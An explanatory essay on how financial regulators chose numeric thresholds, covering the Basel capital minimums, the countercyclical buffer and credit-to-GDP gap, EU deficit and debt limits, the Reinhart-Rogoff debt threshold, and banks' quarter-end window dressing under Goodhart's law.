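Herring suspects that members accepted the minimum easily because it would not inconvenience any major international bank. That seems to conflict with the Committee's figures, in which French and Japanese banks fell short of the requirements under discussion, and British and American banks met them only if subordinated debt counted. The definition of capital explains most of the difference. A bank with equity worth 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, subordinated debt worth 2 percent and eligible share gains worth 2 percent has a ratio of 4 percent on the German definition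 and 8 percent under the accord, so widening the definition helped such a bank as much as halving the minimum would have.

GAO's *International Banking*, a review of six member countries by the US Congress's audit office, found that most of the banks it covered already met or nearly met the interim standard of 7.25 percent.

So the Committee knew roughly how much capital banks had and chose a minimum they could reach. It is much less clear why the number fell from 10 to 9 to 8. A lower number would have let more banks pass, but the change might also have reflected a new definition of capital, since 8 percent under a strict definition can be harder to meet than 10 percent under a loose one. Herring says the Committee "never provided a rationale" for its minimums, and neither he nor Amrein cites any study of past bank losses to explain the choice. The Committee arrived at 8 percent by bargaining,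 and nobody seems to have shown in 1988 that it was safe.

### How the Committee set the numbers after 2008

By 2008 a bank could meet the 8 percent rule with very little equity. Half of the 8 percent could be Tier 2 capital. The Committee had also allowed banks to use hybrids for up to half of Tier 1. Hybrids are securities enough like debt to earn a tax deduction and enough like equity to satisfy supervisors. Herring calculates that this left a minimum of $2 of equity for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. Since risk-weighted assets were roughly half of total assets, the rules allowed a bank to own about $100 of assets for each dollar of equity. Most banks were prudent enough to hold more equity than that.

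Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010, kept the 8 percent total but changed what it had to consist of. Common equity, which is ordinary shareholders' money, must now be at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. A "conservation buffer" adds common equity equal to another 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, which a bank may use in bad times if it restricts payments such as dividends.

This time the Committee explained its method, in a paper on calibration published in October 2010. It defined the minimum as the capital a bank needs for its creditors and trading partners to regard it as viable, and the buffer as the amount a bank should be able to lose in a severe downturn while staying above that minimum. To estimate both, the Committee used stress test results and large banks' past losses relative to their risk-weighted assets, paying most attention to the worst years. A bank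 that starts at 7 percent and loses 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets still has the 4.5 percent minimum, so its creditors should still regard it as viable. If it loses 5 percent, it has only 2 percent left, and its creditors may well withdraw their money.

Regulators could not set the numbers from past losses alone. They also had to decide how bad a year the buffer should cover and how much banks should keep lending during it. Esho and colleagues cite the Committee's estimate that a bank needs between 7 and 12 percent to absorb losses and keep its lending growing at a reasonable rate. They add that deciding what rate is reasonable involves considerable judgment, since some slowdown after a credit boom may be healthy. The 4.5 percent minimum and the 2.5 percent buffer add up to 7 percent, the bottom of the range. The largest global banks can face up to 2.5 percentage points more for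 their size, and the countercyclical buffer can add another 2.5, for a total of 12 percent.

The 3 percent leverage ratio had a weaker basis. Central bankers announced in July 2010 that they would test a 3 percent minimum during a trial period, and they ended up adopting it. Tufts and Moloney note that American banks already faced a 4 percent minimum, although it used a narrower measure of exposure. Volcker had asked for 5 percent in 1984.

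The Committee's members haggled openly again in 2017, when they limited how far banks could reduce their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. Howard Davies, then chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland, wrote in Gulf Times that the Americans' final bid was for the models' total to be at least 75 percent of the standard calculation, the French offered 70, and they settled on 72.5.

### Estimates of the best ratio

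Economists have tried to estimate the best ratio by weighing the cost of capital against the crises it prevents. William Cline's *The Right Balance for Banks*, as summarised by Davies, puts it at 12 to 14 percent of risk-weighted assets. *Optimal Bank Capital* (Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano, 2011) puts it at about 20 percent. In 2016, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis proposed a minimum of 23.5 percent for banks with more than $250 billion in assets, as part of a plan to end government bailouts. The strictest proposal, in Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig's *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), is for equity of 20 to 30 percent of total assets, without risk weights.

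| Proposal | Ratio | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III minimum plus conservation buffer | 7% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Cline | 12–14% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Miles and colleagues | About 20% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Minneapolis Fed | 23.5%, rising to as much as 38% for banks that remain a systemic danger | Risk-weighted assets |
| Admati and Hellwig | 20–30% | Total assets |

Admati and Hellwig's proposal, in the last row, is further from the others than it looks. Cline treats 7 to 8 percent of total assets as equivalent to 12 to 14 percent of risk-weighted assets. By that ratio, Admati and Hellwig propose roughly 35 to 52 percent of risk-weighted assets, several times what Cline recommends.

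Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what extra equity costs. Shareholders demand a higher return than lenders do, which makes equity a more expensive source of funding. But more equity also makes a bank safer, so both shareholders and lenders should accept lower returns. If this effect fully offset the higher cost of equity, extra equity would cost the bank nothing. Cline concludes that the offset is only partial, so loans become somewhat more expensive and growth suffers. Miles and colleagues also find a partial offset, but they estimate that doubling capital would raise banks' average funding cost by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

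Admati and Hellwig object instead that when a bank has to use more equity, taxpayers gain part of what its shareholders lose. Debt is cheap for banks partly because interest is tax-deductible, and partly because lenders expect a rescue if a big bank fails. A bank that uses more equity loses some of these benefits. Anyone who accepts this argument should leave that loss out of the cost calculation, and then there is little reason to stop at 12 or 14 percent.

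The estimates also depend on how much damage a crisis does. Esho and colleagues give two figures for the median loss of output, added up over several years. One study of rich countries found a loss of about 35 percent of a year's GDP, while a Basel Committee review of many studies found 65 percent. The difference depends largely on whether the economy eventually returns to its old path or stays poorer for good.

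As a rough calculation, if one more percentage point of capital raises the cost of credit enough to lower output by 0.1 percent a year, and a crisis costs 35 percent of GDP, the extra point is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.29 percentage points. If a crisis costs 65 percent of GDP, a cut of 0.15 points is enough. If the extra equity also costs half as much as assumed, 0.08 points is enough. Each additional point of capital probably prevents fewer crises than the one before, so a lower break-even figure justifies a higher capital requirement.

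The last input is how large a shock the banks should survive. Miles and colleagues used data on falls in national income over almost 200 years, which include wars and depressions. A sample that begins in 1950 would contain few disasters on that scale, so very high capital would look wasteful. Nobody knows how often such events will happen, and we can't learn this from more banking data from ordinary years.

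Davies doubted that Cline's calculation would end the debate, and it hasn't. Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* said in 2025 that the academic estimates cover "far too wide a range" to settle the question. But all the proposals in the table are above 7 percent, and even Cline's, the most cautious, is above the basic 8 percent that has applied since 1988.

### Which banks failed in 2007 to 2009?

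A regulatory minimum only helps supervisors spot banks that come near it, and hardly any did before the crisis. Tufts and Moloney report that for 15 years after 1992, only about one national bank in 100 had a Tier 1 ratio below 7 percent, when 6 percent was enough to count as "well capitalised". More than 500 American banks then failed in the crisis. That total includes banks outside the OCC's sample, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the minimum clearly gave little warning of the failures.

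Among the biggest banks, the risk-weighted ratio rose when it should have fallen. Between 2000 and 2006, the average Tier 1 ratio of 13 large British, American and Swiss banks rose when measured against risk-weighted assets but fell when measured against total assets. Their assets grew much faster than the risk the rules assigned to them, partly because the banks chose assets with low weights and partly because the way they calculated the weights changed.

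UBS and Credit Suisse, the two big Swiss banks, boasted the most about their capital but had the least relative to their size. In 2006 UBS said that few financial institutions anywhere were better capitalised, and Credit Suisse said that its capital had never been stronger. Both statements were true on the risk-weighted measure, which had existed only since 1988, but neither bank had ever been more leveraged. In October 2008 the Swiss authorities had to rescue UBS.

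In a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England examined whether, among about 100 of the world's largest banks, those that later failed had less capital at the end of 2006. The simple leverage ratio distinguished the failures from the survivors much better than the risk-weighted ratio did. For Haldane, this supported a general argument that simple rules can beat complicated ones when the future is very uncertain. He had already complained, in a 2011 remark that Herring quotes, that capital ratios may have become "too complex to verify".

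Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche reached a compatible result in *Bank Capital: Lessons from the Financial Crisis* by studying banks' share prices in a dozen countries. Before the crisis, investors paid little attention to differences in capital. Once it began, the shares of better-capitalised banks held up better, especially among large banks, and the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. Higher-quality capital, such as equity, also mattered more than other kinds. A bank can lose most of its market value and survive, so share prices don't measure failure directly, but they cover every listed bank, not only the few that collapsed.

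I would not conclude from this that supervisors should have used the leverage ratio alone.

 

Credit Suisse was about as leveraged as UBS in 2006, yet it got through 2008 by raising money from private investors, so the simple leverage ratio could not have been used to tell the two apart. The ratio was also not a binding requirement in many countries at the time, so banks there had no reason to arrange their business around it. That may be part of why it was still informative, and it may become less so now that it is a requirement. Any such comparison also depends on whether rescued banks count as failures, because governments saved many that would otherwise have collapsed.

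Capital is also only one of the things a bank needs to survive. Credit Suisse reported common equity of about 14 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, far above its minimum, and collapsed the following March after customers withdrew their money. The Basel Committee had warned in its original 1987 proposals that capital ratios alone may be "a misleading guide" to banks' relative strength.

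### Did the 8 percent rule raise capital anyway?

A minimum capital ratio can make banks safer without predicting which of them will fail. If every weak bank raised capital to reach 8 percent, regulators could no longer use the ratio to identify the weak banks, but the rule would have made those banks safer.

There is decent evidence that the accord led banks to hold more capital. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* records that by September 1993 all the internationally active banks in the main member countries met the minimum. In the United States, the weakest banks improved most visibly. By 1993 even the bank at the 1st percentile had a Tier 1 ratio of 7.34 percent, well above the 4 percent Tier 1 minimum. McNamara and colleagues credit the accord with a significant improvement in capital.

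The accord explains only part of the rise in capital ratios. From 1985 to 1993, 581 national banks failed, and the average ratio rises when the weakest banks drop out. In 1991 Congress ordered supervisors to act against banks with low capital. A bank can also raise its ratio without adding capital, by lending less. Davies attributes about half of the improvement in European ratios after 2008 to reduced lending.

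Still, without the 8 percent standard, supervisors in 1988 would probably have kept comparing banks with their peers rather than found a better number. Under peer comparison, capital had shrunk for years without any supervisor deciding that it should. Once there was a published minimum, anyone who wanted less capital had to argue for a lower number in front of the other Committee members, and the 8 percent total has survived every revision since. The definition of capital lacked this protection. The Committee halved the equity that banks needed when it let hybrids into Tier 1. Herring thinks the regulators may not have realised what they were allowing, because lobbyists could present the change as a technical adjustment.

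## Can the right cut-off be found in the data?

The Basel Committee gave no rationale for its 8 percent minimum in 1988. After the 2008 crisis, it designed a new requirement, the countercyclical buffer, and searched the record of past banking crises for the cut-offs that would have given the best warning. This method is a good one, but it requires someone to judge whether missed crises or false alarms are worse.

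### The early-warning method

Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made the method standard with *The Twin Crises* (1999), a study of currency and banking crises. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) applied a version of it to banking crises in 36 countries.

They first compiled a list of 49 crises, mostly from published lists, and used their own judgment and letters from central banks to settle some of the dates. Then they picked an indicator, such as the growth of lending, and a cut-off, and went through each country's history quarter by quarter, recording an alarm whenever the indicator was above the cut-off. They counted an alarm as correct if a crisis began within the next three years. They ignored the two years after the start of each crisis, since a warning isn't needed once a crisis has begun.

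The method can fail in two ways. A missed crisis is one that begins without an alarm, and a false alarm is one that no crisis follows. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms and more missed crises. The best indicator they found was the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares a country's total private debt with its long-term trend. These were its results:

| Cut-off for the gap | Crises missed | Calm periods with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
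|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 38% | 43% |
| 6 | 25% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 | 47% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 58% | 5% | 13% |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught. Kaminsky and Reinhart looked for the cut-off with the lowest ratio. In this table that cut-off is 14, but it misses more than half of all crises, so a government that fears crises more than false alarms would not want it. Drehmann and his co-authors could not observe what policymakers want, so they required the indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises and then looked for the lowest ratio. Among the cut-offs that meet this requirement, 10 has the lowest ratio.

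Drehmann and colleagues say their main conclusions would be the same if they had required an indicator to predict half or three-quarters of crises instead. That is true of their ranking of indicators, but among the values they list, the cut-off would be 12 for half and 6 for three-quarters. An official cannot work out which fraction to require from the history of 36 countries.

### The cut-off formula

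The two-thirds requirement is an indirect judgement of how bad a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. It is clearer to state how bad each error is and work out the cut-off from that.

Suppose a crisis is coming with probability *p*. Call the cost of a missed crisis *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. For any cut-off *k*, the expected cost is:

*p* × (share of crises missed) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (share of calm periods flagged) × *F*

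Now lower the cut-off very slightly. The alarm catches a few more crises, namely those where the indicator was just below the old cut-off. If *f*₁(*k*) is how common a reading of *k* is before crises, the saving is proportional to *p* × *f*₁(*k*) × *M*. The alarm also goes off in a few more calm periods. If *f*₀(*k*) is how common the same reading is in calm times, the extra cost is proportional to (1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*k*) × *F*. It pays to keep lowering the cut-off until the two are equal, which happens where:

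*f*₁(*k*) / *f*₀(*k*) = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a reading of *k* is before a crisis than in calm times. The rule works as long as this ratio rises with the indicator, so that a higher reading always means a crisis is more likely.

In a worked example, an indicator follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in calm times and 2 before crises. The example sets *p* at 5 percent, which is realistic because crises came about once every 20 to 25 years in the sample of 36 countries. For these two distributions the likelihood ratio is *e* to the power 2*k* − 2, so the best cut-off is 1 plus half the natural logarithm of the right side of the equation. The last two columns of the table show the number of errors over 1,000 periods, of which 50 come before a crisis.

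| Cost of a missed crisis, in false alarms | Best cut-off | Crises missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 18 | 45 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 8 | 151 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 2 | 411 |

Every row uses the same data. Two officials who agree completely about the history can still want different cut-offs, one at 1.67 and the other at 0.17. The lower cut-off sets off nine times as many false alarms.

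Research can narrow the disagreement, because the cost of a crisis can partly be measured. The two estimates of lost output in the previous section, 35 and 65 percent of a year's GDP, are both serious attempts to do so. Using the higher figure instead of the lower would reduce the best cut-off in this example by about 0.3. The probability of a crisis is also uncertain. If crises occurred in only 2 percent of periods, the middle row's cut-off would rise from 1.00 to 1.47.

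A better indicator helps more. If the average reading before crises were 4 instead of 2, the three cut-offs would be 2.33, 2.00 and 1.58, and at any of them both error rates would be below 6 percent. Officials who weighed the two errors very differently could then settle on 2 and lose little by compromising. So how officials weigh the errors matters most when the indicator is mediocre, as most indicators of financial crises are. The reserve ratios discussed earlier, for instance, left most of the variation in countries' losses unexplained.

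### The countercyclical buffer

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can use when the boom ends. It is meant to protect the financial system as a whole. After a crash, banks that are short of capital stop lending, which makes the recession worse. Supervisors can lift the buffer requirement so that banks have room to keep lending.

To decide when a boom has gone too far, the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts with all lending to households and companies, divided by GDP. It includes loans from lenders other than banks because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed. In many countries this ratio rises for decades as the financial system develops, so a high level is weak evidence of an excessive boom. The *Guidance* therefore uses the credit-to-GDP gap,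 which is the ratio minus its long-term trend, in percentage points.

The trend comes from a statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data. A setting called lambda controls how smooth the curve is. Economists normally set lambda to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The Committee used 400,000, which amounts to assuming that credit cycles last four times as long as business cycles, since 1,600 multiplied by four to the fourth power is about 400,000. At each date, the filter uses only the data up to that date.

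The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 and reaches its maximum, 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, when the gap is 10 or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The Committee's figures for the United Kingdom, where it dates the crisis to the third quarter of 2007, show how the formula would have worked:

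| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

The buffer would have appeared three years before the crisis and reached its maximum with a year to spare.

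The Committee chose 2 and 10 to meet criteria it had written down first. Banks get up to a year to raise the capital, so the gap had to pass the lower point at least two or three years before a crisis. The lower point also had to be high enough that banks would need no buffer in normal times. The upper point had to be low enough for banks to have the full buffer before major crises, such as those in the United States in 2007 and Japan in the 1990s. In the year before their crises, the gap averaged 11.5 in the United States and 10.0 in Britain, so an upper point of 12 would have left banks in both countries slightly short of the full buffer.

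This is a much better justification than anybody offered for 8 percent. The sloping formula is also sensible, because an official who misreads the gap by one point changes the buffer by only about 0.3 percentage points. With a single cut-off, the same error could impose the whole buffer.

But someone still has to choose the criteria. In the first table, moving the cut-off from 10 to 2 catches another 22 percent of crises but also raises false alarms in another 27 percent of calm periods. If crises come every 20 years, that is roughly 20 extra years of false alarm for each extra crisis caught. The Committee decided that those odds justified requiring a small buffer but not a full one.

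The 2.5 percent maximum looks harder to defend. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites a Bank of England analysis that found British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The gap gave the warning in time, but the formula would have produced at most about 70 percent of the capital needed.

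In other countries the gap gave no warning. Germany's gap averaged minus 11 in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007. Switzerland, which had to rescue UBS, averaged about 1. Banks in both countries lost money abroad, but the gap measures lending at home. Basel III partly addresses this by basing each bank's buffer on where its borrowers are, so a Swiss bank with American loans has to hold some of the American buffer.

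### Arguments about the gap

The best-known objection comes from two Federal Reserve economists, Edge and Meisenzahl. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) compares the US gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated with later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself, mostly because the later data changed the estimated trend. Corrections to the lending and GDP figures explained little of the difference.

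Suppose the credit ratio climbs quickly to 110 while the trend is estimated at 104. The gap is 6, so banks must hold a buffer of 1.25 percent. Over the next ten years the ratio keeps climbing and nothing bad happens. Run again with the later data, the filter puts the trend at the original date at 109. The revised gap is 1, which requires no buffer. At the original date, nobody could tell whether the rise was a lasting change or a bubble, because that depended on what happened afterward.

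In a May 2011 draft of the paper, Edge and Meisenzahl imagined a supervisor who imposed the buffer whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. They tried many ways of calculating the trend, but no more than 40 percent of the alarms from any method still looked justified in hindsight. Many of the false alarms fell between 2001 and 2003, when the American economy was in recession or only just recovering. They estimated that the buffer could have reduced lending by up to 9 percent in the quarter with the worst error.

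This is a serious problem for anyone who uses today's gap to measure how excessive lending is, but less so for anyone who uses it only as a warning sign. Drehmann and his co-authors also calculated each trend from earlier data alone, so the error rates in the first table already include the effect of bad trend estimates. Even so, the gap did better than the alternatives. But those rates are averages over many countries, so they don't help an American bank that would have had to cut lending in a recession because of a false alarm.

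Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected that the gap often rises in recessions because GDP falls before lending does, and they wanted to tie the buffer to GDP growth instead. But when Drehmann and colleagues tested how well each measure caught two-thirds of crises, GDP growth had a noise-to-signal ratio of 60 percent at best, against 16 percent for the gap. Inflation-adjusted lending also kept growing in more than half of the recessions they studied. Part of the dispute is about what the buffer is for. Drehmann and colleagues accepted that GDP growth would be the natural guide if the aim were to smooth the business cycle, but they wanted only to protect banks from the build-up of risk across the system.

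The elaborate filter may also be unnecessary. Jylhä and Lof's *Mind the Basel gap* found that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters, a simple subtraction, and that the two predict crises equally well. Drehmann and James Yetman, who defend the gap, acknowledged the filter's drawbacks but found problems with the proposed replacements as well, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*.

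Everybody seems to agree that the gap is no use for deciding when to release the buffer. After a crisis starts, GDP falls while lending often keeps growing, because companies draw on credit lines they already have. The gap can therefore stay high for a year or two, when banks most need the capital. Interest rates on risky bonds react faster, but they also jump when there is no banking crisis.

### Guided discretion

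The Basel Committee did not make its formula binding. Under an arrangement called guided discretion, each country's authority must calculate the gap, publish it regularly and take it into account, but may set a higher or lower buffer if it explains why. The economists who proposed the gap had recommended something similar. In *Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2010), Drehmann, Borio and colleagues concluded that some judgment seemed inevitable.

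The argument for judgment is that an official may know why the indicator is wrong. The Committee advises authorities that following the gap may not be appropriate if it has risen only because GDP fell. An official who noticed this in 2001 could have avoided the false alarms that Edge and Meisenzahl found.

The argument against guided discretion is political. During a boom, borrowers are happy, banks are profitable and hardly anyone is defaulting, so an official who demands more capital will be unpopular and may appear to be wrong for years. A binding rule would spare officials from having to defend that demand. Guided discretion protects them less. They can point to a published number and ask their critics to explain it away, but an official who would rather wait can explain it away too.

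The gap has lost some of its standing over time. In 2010 the Basel Committee justified using it partly by its "demonstrated usefulness" as an indicator in many countries. The Committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), omits that phrase and mentions only the gap's close link to the buffer's purpose. The change could be just editing, but it fits with many authorities' decision to stop waiting for the gap to widen before requiring a buffer.

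They have done this by adopting a positive neutral rate, a buffer that banks must hold even when risks look normal. By November 2024, the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had such a rate or were introducing one. The targets ranged from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that it no longer needed to find excessive credit growth before requiring a buffer. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge "positive neutral" approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reported a separate count by European authorities of 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone. Some of them are still raising their rates. In July 2026 Lithuania announced an increase from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, according to the ECB's *Macroprudential measures*.

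One reason for the change is that authorities doubt they can spot danger in time. Another is that some shocks have nothing to do with lending. The Bank of England released its buffer after the Brexit referendum and again in the pandemic, and no credit indicator could have predicted either event.

In terms of the formula, these authorities have lowered the cut-off for the first part of the buffer so far that it is always exceeded. They accept a small, permanent false alarm in return for always having some buffer when a crisis comes. This is reasonable if the indicator is poor and a missed crisis is very expensive. The question then becomes how large the buffer should be rather than when to require it, and data do not settle that either. The Dutch central bank based its 2 percent partly on the 12 billion euros that Dutch banks lost between 2007 and 2016, but it also wanted a buffer large enough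 for a release to help and small enough not to burden banks too much. Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues (2025) found in *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* that most euro-area authorities have combined several methods.

### Two numbers for government debt

Of two famous limits on governments' own borrowing, the one chosen for convenience has lasted better than the one that came out of research.

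European Union countries are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Guy Abeille, a former official in the French budget ministry, told French newspapers where the number came from. In 1981 President François Mitterrand wanted a simple rule to help him refuse his ministers' requests for money, and Abeille and a colleague had to produce one quickly. They expressed the deficit as a share of GDP mainly because it sounded economic, and they settled on 3 percent because 1 percent was out of reach and 2 percent would have been too tight. By Abeille's account, this took less than an hour and involved no theory.

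A decade later the number went into the Maastricht Treaty, together with a limit on total government debt of 60 percent of GDP, which was close to the average among member states at the time. The two limits fit together if the economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation. If GDP is 100 and debt is 60, GDP next year will be 105. The government can then borrow 3, because a debt of 63 is still 60 percent of GDP.

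The 3 percent limit follows from the arithmetic only once someone has chosen a debt level and assumed a growth rate, and the calculation doesn't show that 60 percent is a safe level of debt. The growth rate also has to hold. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year instead of 5, a government that always borrows 3 percent of GDP ends up with debt of about 100 percent of GDP.

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted the postwar years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by government debt: below 30 percent of GDP, 30 to 60, 60 to 90, and above 90. Growth averaged around 3 or 4 percent a year in the first three groups and minus 0.1 percent in the last. The paper described 90 percent as a threshold, and politicians who wanted to cut spending quoted it widely.

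Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and published a correction in 2013, in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* A formula had left out five countries, and some years of data were missing for others. The weighting mattered more, because Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's high-debt years and then given every country equal weight. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4 percent. New Zealand had only one in the calculation, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. The average for these two countries is minus 2.6 percent if each country counts equally, and plus 1.9 percent if each year does. After all the corrections, average growth was 2.2 percent in the group above 90 percent and 3.2 percent in the next group down.

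Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied leaving out data selectively. They defended their weighting, arguing that without it a few countries with long spells of high debt would dominate the result. They also pointed out that growth was still about 1 percentage point lower when debt was above 90 percent of GDP, close to the difference in medians in their original paper.

That is a fair defence of the claim that high debt and slow growth go together, but not of the 90% cut-off. Reinhart and Rogoff chose 90% as the edge of a group before they calculated anything, so their averages could not have shown that growth changes there rather than at 80% or 110%. The cut-off had looked like a discovery because growth appeared to collapse above it, but most of that collapse disappeared after the corrections. The averages also do not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises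 debt, because a country's debt rises as a share of GDP when its economy stops growing, even if its government borrows no more than before.

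## How do banks and governments game a threshold?

Even a cut-off that fits past data well may stop working once it becomes a rule. Banks and governments had no reason to be on one side of the line when the old data was collected. The rule gives them one, so those near the line change what they do, or at least what they report.

Charles Goodhart, the historian of the Basel Committee, described this problem while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. British officials had noticed that the money supply moved together with incomes and inflation, so they tried setting targets for it. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that whichever measure of money they targeted soon stopped moving with incomes and inflation. Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper, quoted by Central Banking, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control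 purposes". This is Goodhart's law. Most people know it in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. The 8 percent ratio became a poorer guide to which banks were weak partly because some weak banks raised real capital to meet it. One way to tell gaming from compliance is to check whether the risk fell along with the reported figure and stayed down. A bank that sells its riskiest loans for good has done what regulators hoped, but one that sells them on 30 December and buys them back on 2 January has not. Gaming is often legal. Economists use the term regulatory arbitrage when a firm rearranges its business to lower a requirement without lowering its risk to match.

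### Shrinking on the reporting date

Overnight business is the easiest to rearrange for a single day. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a dealer sells securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next morning, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at 2 percent a year. The dealer hands over about $10.1 million of US Treasury notes and repays $10,000,556 the next day.

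Suppose a bank has capital of 3.1 and total exposure of 110. Its leverage ratio is 2.8 percent, which is below the 3 percent minimum. On the last day of the quarter, it lets 10 of repo borrowing lapse, along with the lending that this money financed. Exposure falls to 100 and the bank reports a ratio of 3.1 percent. The next morning it borrows and lends the 10 again. If its supervisor checks only quarter-end figures, the bank passes every time, even though its ratio is below the minimum for almost the whole quarter.

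Munyan looked for this in confidential daily records of the American tri-party repo market, where two large banks settle the trades. The records cover July 2008 to July 2014, when the market financed about $1.7 trillion of securities a day. The table compares borrowing around the end of a quarter with its usual level, in billions of dollars:

| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Usual borrowing | Change on the last day of the quarter | Change on the first day of the next |
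|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 725 | −11 | +7 |
| Europe | 856 | −151 | −62 |
| Japan | 43 | −9 | −5 |
| Whole market | 1,749 | −169 | −55 |

The total fall is about a tenth of the market, and more than double the $76 billion drop during the turmoil of 2008. The changes at American banks are too small to distinguish from chance. Munyan's explanation is that American banks had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, so shrinking for one day helped them little, while foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures. Earlier studies had found a mild effect at best, and Munyan points out that they used data on American bank holding companies.

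Munyan's evidence suggests that the dealers, rather than their lenders, caused the fall. Money market funds supply much of the cash in this market, and before September 2013 they had about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they could not invest anywhere, so withdrawals by their own investors did not seem to have left them short of money to lend. A foreign dealer's leverage in one quarter also strongly predicted how far it would pull back at the end of the next. Dealers sold bonds from government-backed agencies heavily in the last days of a quarter, then bought them back as soon as the new one began.

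Basel III later made the leverage ratio a requirement, and again the reporting rules differed. American banks calculated their exposure as a daily average, while banks in the euro area reported it at the end of the quarter. *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market* estimates that such regional differences increased European dealers' window dressing by 80 percent.

This is fairly good evidence that averaging works, although American and European banks differ in other ways too. The leverage ratio is probably not the only cause of the quarter-end pullback. *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* (Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large foreign dealers were still pulling back every quarter, by an amount that had barely changed in three years. It noted that the habit seems to predate the American version of the Basel leverage ratio and that similar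 behaviour appears at many month-ends. In 2019 the Basel Committee told banks to disclose a leverage ratio based on daily averages of their repo business, but it left countries free to apply the minimum itself to quarter-end figures.

### Year-end scores at the largest banks

The extra capital requirement for the largest global banks gave them a similar reason to shrink at the end of each year, because the Basel framework used only year-end figures. Supervisors calculate each bank's share of worldwide activity on about a dozen indicators, such as total size and derivatives, then combine the shares into a score in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital equal to at least 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises at 230, 330 and so on, usually by half a percentage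 point. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets that lowers its score from 235 to 228 therefore needs $2.5 billion less capital.

*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs approximate quarterly G-SIB scores for 97 euro-area banks from 2014 to 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by about 2 basis points at banks that did not have to report their data, between 5 and 6 at reporting banks that were not G-SIBs, and 14 at G-SIBs. Among the reporting banks, scores fell more at those that had been close to a threshold the year before. Banks with a lot of repo business cut their scores by about 7 basis points more than others.

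The bands are 100 points wide, so a fall of 14 points matters only to a bank near the edge of one. The data also begin after banks had learned about the coming surcharge, so Behn and his co-authors couldn't compare how banks behaved before and after the news. They acknowledged that banks had dressed up their year-end accounts even before then. They also found that the largest banks' scores fell slowly over the whole period, as regulators had intended.

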